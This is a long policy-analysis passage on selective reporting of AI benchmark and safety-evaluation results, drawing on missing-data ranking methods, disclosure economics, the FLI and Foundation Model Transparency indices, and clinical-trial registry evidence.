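Real coverage tables have dozens of models with different scores missing, and researchers have developed methods for ranking them all together. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early method for language-processing systems that lack scores on whole tasks.

Their method uses the order of the systems on each task and ignores how far apart their scores are. Suppose A beats a third developer, C, on some test and B has no score. B could have come first, second or third. The method treats these three orders as equally likely, which gives B a one-in-three chance of beating A and a two-in-three chance of beating C. It compares every pair of systems on every task this way, adds up the results, and ranks the systems by their totals. The last step is a *Borda count*, a voting method that gives each candidate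 points for every rival it beats.

When only A and B are compared, each of the five missing tests counts as half a win for both. If ties also count as half, A wins by 5.5 to 4.5, so the method ranks them correctly. With all ten results, the score would have been 8 to 2.

The assumption about missing scores rewards selective reporting. When three developers are compared, each gets two points for coming first on a test, one for coming second and none for coming last. A missing score earns one point on average, the same as second place. A developer therefore moves up the ranking if it hides all its last-place results, and moves down if it can't afford to run a test it would have won.

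Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores from real benchmarks and comparing the new ranking with the complete one. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, the method's rankings stayed closer to the complete ranking than plain averages did, by more than 10 points of rank correlation. But they deleted the scores at random, which made the gaps MCAR, so the test did not show how well the method works when scores are deliberately withheld.

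Later methods try to predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 188 models and 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. After removing near-duplicates and the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, they had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the pairs. They found that two numbers per model predict most of its scores, and their program, BenchPress, uses this to fill every gap. When they hid known scores from it, its typical error was 4.6 points. For models newer than its training data, the typical error was 4.8 points when it was given five known scores per model.

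That is impressive for such a sparse table, and it could save an evaluator a lot of money. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check the predictions only against published scores. They acknowledge that the gaps aren't random, since most of the published scores are for popular models and benchmarks, and that scores reported by developers may be too favourable.

The two-developer example shows how misleading such a check can be. If we hide each of B's five published rates in turn and predict it by adding the average difference on the other four tests to A's rate, the typical error is 1.25 points, which looks excellent. The same method misses the five unpublished rates by 9 to 24 points, with a typical error of 19. Someone who had only the published rates could not discover this.

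Other recent work on filling or using sparse tables has the same limitation, because its methods cannot be checked against scores that were never public. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which is about choosing the most informative benchmarks to run, states that its procedure for sparse tables assumes scores are MAR. It also finds that too few models in the BenchPress table have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate well how the benchmarks are related. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests a more general gap-filling program, MatrixFormer, by hiding most of the known scores of about a tenth of the models at a time.

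Running even a small part of the missing test may help more than a better prediction method. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes models that have answered some of a test's questions from models that have answered none. When a result is withheld, outsiders normally have no answers, but they can collect some themselves if they can buy access to the model and the questions are public. With 50 prompts from test 10, an outsider would estimate B's failure rate at 65%, give or take about 13 points, which is precise enough to show that the imputed 41% was much too low.

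### Untested cells in combined capability scales

Some published scales combine many benchmarks into one number per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, but most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

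The index borrows a method from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available scores and doesn't fill in missing ones.

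Leaving a cell out still involves an assumption about it. The index uses a single number, C, to predict a model's score on every benchmark, so it in effect assumes that a model would have scored about what its other results predict on any benchmark it wasn't tested on. By Rubin's conditions, this is fine if the gaps are missing at random (MAR), as many of them probably are. For example, evaluators rarely give an old, weak model the hardest mathematics problems, and its low scores on easier tests explain why.

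The assumption can fail because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. If a Claude model had no GeoBench score, the formula would overestimate how well it would do on that test. Ho and colleagues recognise that one number can't fully describe a model, and they chose to use one mainly for simplicity.

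A comparison can also fail because developers choose what to publish. Epoch AI's formula predicts that a model with a true capability of 145 on the ECI scale will score 49% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and that a model at 150 will score 59%. If the first model's scores vary around the predictions, and its developer publishes only those that are about ten points too high on benchmarks like this one, the model will look like a 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a difference of five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete, as METR measures it.

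Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers might release only their best scores. To address this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are flattering. This works well for general ability, since only 14 of the 59 benchmarks are listed as developer-reported, and most of those are older tests such as MMLU. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four usable scores. However, the published margin of error is calculated from the available scores and doesn't account for selectively missing ones.

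The same approach would be less reliable for safety. Few outside bodies can run bioweapons tests or get access to a model without its safeguards, so a safety index would depend more on the developers' own figures. It is also less plausible that a single number could summarize safety. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor on everyday coding tasks but worse in AISI's hacking exercises, so a formula based only on the coding result would have predicted the hacking result badly. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and governance disclosure separately rather than as one safety score.

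An index for a single type of risk would avoid some of this. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, and its cybersecurity version adds benchmarks that the general index lacks. But a narrower index uses fewer tests, so each withheld result matters more. Hiding low scores raises a general index, but the likely error in an index of dangerous capabilities is the opposite, because hiding high scores for hacking or virology would make it too low for the models that deserve the most attention.

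## What should a reader infer when a developer says nothing?

The economist Sanford Grossman argued in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality that if a seller could easily prove a product is good and doesn't, buyers should assume it's bad. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model of a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity he sells. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product and can conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them. If the argument held for AI developers, readers could work out roughly how bad a withheld safety result was.

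### How silence can give away the worst result

Suppose developers W, X, Y and Z all ran the same safety test, and their models failed 4%, 20%, 25% and 27% of the prompts. Readers know these four rates but not which rate belongs to which developer.

If none of the four developers publishes, readers' best guess for each is the average, 19%. W would look much better if it published its 4%, so it does. Readers then know that the other three average 24%, which gives X a reason to publish its 20%, and so on.

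| Developers still silent | Readers' estimate for each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 19% | W (4%) |
| X, Y, Z | 24% | X (20%) |
| Y, Z | 26% | Y (25%) |
| Z | 27% | nobody |

Z's silence doesn't help it, because readers know that the only rate left is 27%. Each developer can work through the table in advance, so W, X and Y may all publish on the same day instead of taking turns.

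The salesman in Milgrom's model can also be vague, as long as his report is true. Y might announce only that its failure rate is "below 30%". Readers with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" would assume the worst rate that fits, 27%, so Y does better to give the exact figure. Such a reader would take "the model performed well against jailbreaks" to mean the lowest score that the developer could honestly describe that way.

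The argument assumes that publishing is free, that readers can check the numbers, that everyone knows each developer has a result, and that readers are sceptical. These assumptions often don't hold for safety evaluations.

### When publishing is costly or hard to check

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed in 1983 that the chain can stop partway if disclosure itself harms the discloser. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as a failure rate five points higher would. W still publishes, because it gains 15 points. X would gain only four, so it stays silent along with Y and Z. Readers who understand this will estimate a 24% failure rate for all three, which is right on average but four points too high for X and three points too low for Z.

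A developer might not publish a safety test result because writing it up takes staff time, or because publishing it could reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, though a single score rarely poses much risk of either.

Milgrom's argument also holds only if everyone agrees on which results are good. A high hacking score may alarm a regulator but impress a company that wants to use the model to find bugs in its own software. If the developer says nothing about hacking, readers can't tell which audience it was worried about.

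Readers must also be able to trust what developers publish. If nobody could check the figures, Z could claim a 4% failure rate too. Epoch AI found no gross exaggeration when it reran a public science test, but outsiders can't rerun a safety test that uses private questions. The less readers trust published figures, the less W gains by publishing an honest one, and the less readers could infer from its silence.

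### When readers don't know whether a result exists

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye considered what happens when investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, and one with bad news can pretend to know nothing.

Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having run the test, and that its failure rate is equally likely to be 4%, 20%, 25% or 27%. Developers with the two lower rates publish them and developers with the two higher rates don't. Half of all developers are then silent because they have no result, and a quarter are silent because they are hiding one. For a developer with no result, the best guess is the overall average, 19%. The hidden rates average 26%. Readers' estimate for a silent developer is therefore:

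(0.50 × 19 + 0.25 × 26) ÷ 0.75 = 21.3%

A developer with a 25% failure rate stays silent because publishing would make it look worse, while one with a 20% rate publishes because silence would make it look worse. Only one in three silent developers is hiding a result. The others haven't run the test, and readers judge them slightly more harshly than they deserve.

If each developer has a 90% chance of having run the test, the same calculation gives an estimate of 24.7%, and about 82% of silent developers are hiding a result. The right inference from silence therefore depends heavily on how likely the developer is to have run the test.

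SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 Chinese releases, and for most of them outsiders have little idea whether anyone ran a test. Silence about any one of them is therefore weak evidence of a bad result. If Anthropic dropped the Virology Capabilities Test from its next system card without explanation, that would be more suspicious, because the company has run the test on several recent models.

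The missing AISI result for Mythos 5.1 is a different case, because without access at launch AISI had no result for anyone to hide.

A developer that says nothing in public may also have told others privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly focus on private disclosure. A government may therefore know about and act on a bad result that customers never see.

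### When readers are too trusting

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the economists' argument in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. Another player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom expected, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender stayed silent.

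In fact, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see. Receivers didn't need to assume the worst to be sceptical enough. If senders hid every 1 and 2 and revealed everything else, for example, the right guess when a sender stayed silent would be 1.5, but a receiver who read nothing into the silence would guess 3.

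Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected each other to do. Senders' beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to be trusting tended to withhold more. The receivers' guesses largely matched their own stated beliefs, which suggests they misjudged what silence meant rather than just guessing carelessly.

If readers like these assume a figure of 19% for any silent developer, only W would publish. X, Y and Z actually average 24%, so silence makes them look five points better, on average, than they are.

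Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust when players didn't get repeated feedback. AI customers rarely get such feedback either. A hospital that buys Z's model may never see a test result that Z withheld, so it can't learn from having trusted Z too much. The laboratory players also knew when a sender had said nothing, whereas a system card doesn't normally list the tests it leaves out. Many readers of system cards are therefore probably even less sceptical than the players were, although regulators and professional evaluators may do better. A column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence implies.

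### Three ways to score a missing entry

Anyone who ranks developers has to decide how to score results that developers don't publish. Suppose a ranking uses five tests, each scored from 0 to 4. Developer P gets a 3 on three tests and publishes nothing on the other two, and developer Q gets a 2.5 on all five.

| Treatment of missing entries | P's average | Q's average | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
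| Count them as failures | 1.8 | 2.5 | Q |
| Leave them out | 3.0 | 2.5 | P |
| Treat them as unknown | 1.8 to 3.4 | 2.5 | can't tell |

Leaving missing entries out of the average rewards P for hiding any grade below 3. Counting them as failures removes that incentive, because no published grade can be lower than the zero P would get for not publishing. It also works when readers are too trusting, because the ranking already includes a penalty for missing results. But P's average of 1.8 is accurate only if P would have scored zero on both missing tests.

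Treating the entries as unknown gives a range that reflects the uncertainty, like the bounds calculated earlier for failure rates. But it doesn't identify a winner here, and many people who consult a ranking want one.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a developer's silence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven independent experts graded the companies from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Each expert covered the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five replied.

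| Company | Answered the survey | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | 0.87 |
| xAI | no | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | no | 0.47 |
| Mistral | no | 0.33 |

The five companies that answered have an average grade of 1.83, and the other four average 0.58. The five also took the top five places, which would happen once in 126 times if answering had nothing to do with rank. So answering and rank are probably linked, but that doesn't mean silence caused the low grades.

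Part of the link is automatic, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If every indicator in that domain and every domain counted equally, this indicator could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points, a small part of the 1.25-point gap. The answers probably matter more as evidence for other indicators. For example, Meta and Google DeepMind haven't published whistleblowing policies, but the institute learned something about their arrangements from survey answers and related documents.

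Good safety practices could also lead to both high grades and a survey response. A company with a large safety team has more to report and more people to fill in a questionnaire. Answering the survey isn't enough on its own to earn high grades. Z.ai replied and still got an F in three of the six domains, finishing 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply.

xAI looks like a better example of silence hurting a company. It failed to answer for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. But reviewers criticised its lack of data on how well its model can do AI research, and reports that people had used its Grok model to make nude images of others, including minors. Both would have counted against xAI even if it had filled in the survey.

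The scores also don't establish that the silent companies are less safe. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The evidence reviewers received on biological and chemical risk had "Not Mentioned" entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. All three got an F for risk assessment. That grade is fair if they didn't run the tests, but too harsh if they ran them privately and found little danger.

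The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. The grading scale defines an F in governance as having no credible accountability framework, so a company that keeps its framework private could easily get the same grade as a company that has none.

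The "current harms" domain depends less on what companies disclose, because it draws heavily on outside safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Converted into points, the grades in this domain average about 1.8 for the companies that answered and 0.6 for those that didn't, almost the same gap as in the overall scores. This is some evidence that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have less safe products, so silence can't explain all of their low grades. But a reader would have this evidence from the benchmarks and incidents even if all nine companies had answered. Alibaba Cloud got a C− in this domain without answering, the same as Z.ai and better than Meta's D−.

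An unanswered survey is also weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing policies, and others covered safety teams and the use of models inside the company. A company might skip such a survey because its whistleblowing policy is poor, even if its virology results are good.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem because it measures disclosure itself. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company published the results of its risk tests when it released a model, or named the outside bodies that had tested the model beforehand. A developer that publishes no risk results gets no point for them, whether or not it ran the tests, which is correct for a measure of disclosure.

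The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score means that it discloses a lot, but a developer could score well and still release a dangerous model.

Wan and colleagues also give developers credit for explaining some gaps. A developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy the training used. It can still get the point by saying so and naming the company that has the information. In Dye's model, a developer without a result can't distinguish itself from one that is hiding something. Naming the company that has the missing figure helps a developer show that it isn't hiding the result, because readers can ask that company.

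Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and received reports from seven. They scored six more from public documents and left out the other ten. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports was 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. One company that declined didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

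Leaving out ten companies makes the average hard to generalise. The average for all 23 companies could have been anywhere from 23, if the ten had all scored zero, to 66, if they had all scored 100.

Refusing to take part is a poor guide to how open a company is. Anthropic didn't submit a report to Wan and colleagues but outscored Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all did. Anthropic and Z.ai both answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, although Z.ai had not responded when Wan and colleagues contacted it under its old name, Zhipu. Companies may decide whether to take part based partly on who is asking and how much work the answers would take.

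Taking part can still raise a company's score. After Wan and colleagues sent out draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Such a rise is legitimate in an index of disclosure but would be misleading in an index of safety, because responding to draft scores doesn't make a model safer.

Sometimes the developer has disclosed the information and the reader has missed it. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched public documents and had an AI agent search separately. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company. If specialists can miss that much, a reader who finds nothing in one system card shouldn't conclude that the developer has said nothing.

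The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but that doesn't mean that companies cut their disclosures by that much, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Some companies did stop publishing particular figures. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Since it had been able to produce those figures a year earlier, "we don't know" would be a less convincing explanation from it than from a company that had never published them.

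### When to penalise silence

The case for penalising silence is strongest when a developer clearly has the result, is free to publish it and could easily do so. Suppose a regulator knows that ten companies have run the same jailbreak test. It can count a missing score as a failure without guessing why the company withheld it, because a company with a good score can avoid the penalty by publishing, and a company with a bad score gains nothing by hiding it.

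Penalizing a developer for a missing result makes less sense if the developer can't provide it. When a government blocks a test or an outside evaluator runs out of money, lowering the developer's score won't produce the result. A small developer may be unable to afford an expensive human trial. A developer that can afford better tests might still run the easiest version it can find to avoid a score of zero. If the penalty applied only to results known to exist, developers would have a reason not to test at all.

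Penalizing missing results also makes risk estimates less accurate. A regulator with enough staff to inspect ten models for biological risk might treat every missing virology score as the most dangerous possible score. Hundreds of small, undocumented models would then rank above Mythos 5.1, whose published virology score is far above the human experts' average. The regulator would do better to treat the missing scores as unknown and choose which models to inspect using what it does know, such as each model's size and general ability.

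A customer can insist on disclosure without assuming that a silent developer is unsafe. A hospital might refuse to buy any model without a published jailbreak score, just as it might refuse a drug without trial results, even if it has no idea how well the model would have done. Rankings can separate disclosure from performance by reporting the share of tests each score covers. They would then show P with an average of 3.0 on 60% of the tests and Q with 2.5 on all of them, and the hospital could ask P for the other two results before choosing.

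## What did clinical trial registries reveal about selective reporting, and does the lesson carry over?

When a system card doesn't report a result, readers often can't tell whether the developer has one. Readers of medical journals used to have the same problem. A company could test a pill in five trials and publish only the two in which it worked, and doctors would have no way of knowing about the other three. A *trial registry* is a public list in which researchers describe a trial before they know its results.

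### How a registry works

The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that researchers would have to register a trial in advance to publish it, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports more than 500,000 registered studies as of July 2024, although the law doesn't cover most of them.

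An entry describes the trial's design, who can take part and which outcomes the researchers will measure. The *primary outcome* is the main measure of whether the treatment works, and the others are secondary. The registry dates each entry and keeps old versions, so anyone can see what the researchers planned and what they changed later.

Suppose a company registers a trial of a blood-pressure drug and names blood pressure after 12 weeks as the primary outcome. Its article reports a fall after six weeks and doesn't mention week 12. The trial looks like a success to anyone who reads only the article. Readers who also check the registry entry can see that the main result is missing, but not what it was.

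Naming the outcomes in advance matters because some results look good by luck. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, and about half of such chance results favour the drug. A trial of a useless drug with 27 unrelated outcomes therefore has about a 50% chance of showing at least one significant benefit (1 − 0.975²⁷). Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the chance, but researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results will still find a false success far too often.

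### Plans compared with publications

Before registries, most trial plans sat in private files. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) searched the paper files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark. They found 274 plans, or *protocols*, for randomised trials from 1994 and 1995. Researchers had published results from 102 of these trials, with a median of 27 outcomes per trial.

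In the median trial, 50% of the outcomes about whether the treatment worked, and 65% of those about harm, lacked enough published detail for a *meta-analysis*, a statistical combination of several studies. Researchers were more likely to fully report statistically significant results than non-significant ones, and for outcomes about whether the treatment worked, the odds were 2.4 times as high. At that ratio, researchers who fully reported 50% of their non-significant results would fully report about 71% of their significant ones.

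Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the protocol and the article. In 20 trials, a planned primary outcome was missing from the article, and in 11, the article included a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. Only two trials had formally changed their primary outcome with the ethics committee's approval. An early review of such studies, *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, found that 40% to 62% of trials had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome.

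Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said they had not, although their own protocols and articles showed otherwise. Some may have forgotten, since the trials were years old. But the denials suggest that a questionnaire, such as the one the Future of Life Institute sends to AI companies, is a poor way to discover missing results unless somebody can check the answers.

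After seeing a list of their missing outcomes, some of the researchers explained why they hadn't reported them. For outcomes about whether the treatment worked, the most common reasons were that the result wasn't statistically significant, that the journal had too little space and that the outcome wasn't clinically important. Researchers gave each reason for seven of the 23 trials with an explanation.

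### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives trial protocols before the studies begin, and a company seeking approval for a drug must submit the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA's files therefore include failed trials that were never published in a journal. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for four newer antidepressants in a follow-up under the same title.

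| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Negative or questionable trials published as such | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Negative or questionable trials published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Negative or questionable trials not published | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
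| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

A trial counted as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo on the planned primary outcome. The effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.31 means patients on the drug did better on average than those on placebo by about a third of the usual spread between patients.

For the older drugs, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective than they were. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so omitting trials exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them.

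The follow-up found that researchers openly reported 47% of negative trials for the newer drugs, up from 11% for the older ones (four of 37, slightly more than the original study counted). Researchers openly reported every trial of the two newest drugs, but published none of the five negative trials of another, vilazodone.

Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a single article, which pooled them and handled dropouts with a different method from the one planned. The pooled result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's results from the planned method, the effect size was 0.10 and could easily have been zero.

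The four newer drugs are a small sample, and the gap between the FDA's figures and the journals' disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. They think registration and reporting rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it without them.

### Switched outcomes and the journals' replies

A registry entry does little good if nobody compares it with the article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial in five leading medical journals for six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were officially listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes if they say so in the article, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

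For each trial, the team looked for a public protocol from before the trial began and used the registry entry if there wasn't one. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome. This took one to seven hours per trial.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 undeclared new outcomes. The team sent the journal a correction letter for each of the 58.

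| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The two journals that published no letters had the best records on primary outcomes, so a journal's willingness to print criticism was a poor guide to how well it reported trials. The Lancet printed most of the letters it received, but took an average of 150 days.

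Editors at JAMA and the New England Journal said they lacked space for every planned outcome, but the articles included an average of more than five undeclared new outcomes each. Editors at Annals replied that planning outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that a plan can turn out to be a bad one, but CONSORT already allows for that, and the objection doesn't explain why the change should go undisclosed. Editors at the New England Journal also pointed out that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this takes several hours per article.

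Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the switches changed anyone's view of a treatment, and many of the missing secondary outcomes were probably unimportant. But they cite an earlier review in which eight studies had looked at the effect of switching, which favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

### Harms missing from published reports

Most of these studies focused on whether treatments work. The evidence on harms is closer to AI safety results, and it comes mainly from *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016). This review covered 28 studies that compared published and unpublished information on *adverse events*, which are harms that occur during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them.

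Some of the studies matched each published article with an unpublished document on the same trial, such as the company's full report. A median of 46% of the articles had information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents. Someone who read the articles alone would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events (range 43% to 100%).

Adding the unpublished data made the estimated risk more precise in 15 of 20 meta-analyses, but it seldom changed the conclusion. In three cases an apparent increase in risk became statistically significant, and in one it stopped being significant. Golder and colleagues warn that 20 meta-analyses are a tiny sample of the thousands that exist. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to publish a comparison that finds a large gap, which would make the typical gap look bigger than it is.

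Most of the harms could be missing without changing the conclusion, because trials measure risk by comparing two groups. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients on a drug get a rash, and 30 of 1,000 on a placebo. The drug doubles the risk, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 3.1 times. If the article leaves out half of the rashes in each group, the numbers are 30 and 15. The drug still doubles the risk, and only the margin of error changes, widening to about 1.1 to 3.7 times.

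An AI safety test usually has no placebo group. If a developer leaves out half of its model's 60 failures in 1,000 prompts, readers see a 3% failure rate instead of the true 6%. A comparison with another developer would still be fair if both left out the same share, but there is no reason to expect them to. Missing harms could therefore distort AI safety comparisons more than they distorted these meta-analyses.

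Researchers still report harms less fully than benefits. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society describes a study of trials that regulators requested after approving a drug. Sponsors posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 88.9% of the completed efficacy trials but only 65% of the safety trials.

### Did registration make false successes rarer?

If researchers used to choose their best outcomes after seeing the results, registration should have reduced the number of successful trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of these, whatever the result.

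Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

Chance can't explain such a large drop. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to report one of those measures as the main result, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

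But a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes between them. Ordinary heart care improved, for instance, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute also became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, but they say their study can't show cause and effect.

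Another problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials, according to the list in the paper, received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. The researchers on those trials can't have registered their outcomes there before starting work. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results, which may be when most switching happens. Registration probably explains some of the fall in successes, but nobody can tell how much from these data.

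### Compliance with the reporting law

The 2007 US law also requires many sponsors to post a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. They must do this even if no journal publishes the trial. The government clarified the rules in a regulation that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

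DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 23% late, and had posted nothing for the other 36%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. US government agencies did worst, with only 31% on time, so a profit motive can't be the main reason for late reporting. Small sponsors did much worse than those with many registered trials, which suggests some small sponsors lacked the staff or experience to comply.

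DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that the FDA was enforcing the law. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in potential fines that the government hadn't collected.

The FDA has since become more active. On 30 March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results, and asked them to comply voluntarily. RAPS reported that, in the agency's own analysis, 29.6% of trials very probably covered by the law had no results on the registry. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026) explains that the figure excludes the earliest-stage trials of drugs and devices.

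That is better than the 36% in 2019, but the two analyses may have selected trials differently, and the newer figure counts late results as reported. Late reporting is still common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that sponsors took more than a year on average to post their results. In October 2026 the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

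Late registration weakens the system too, because an entry made after a trial has started is poor evidence of the original plan. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

The registry does at least let outsiders count missing results. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a public tracker of overdue trials, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA doesn't publish one. Nobody could build such a tracker for AI safety tests today. SemiAnalysis could count Chinese models without published results, but it had no list of the tests the developers had planned.

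### A tool for judging missing evidence

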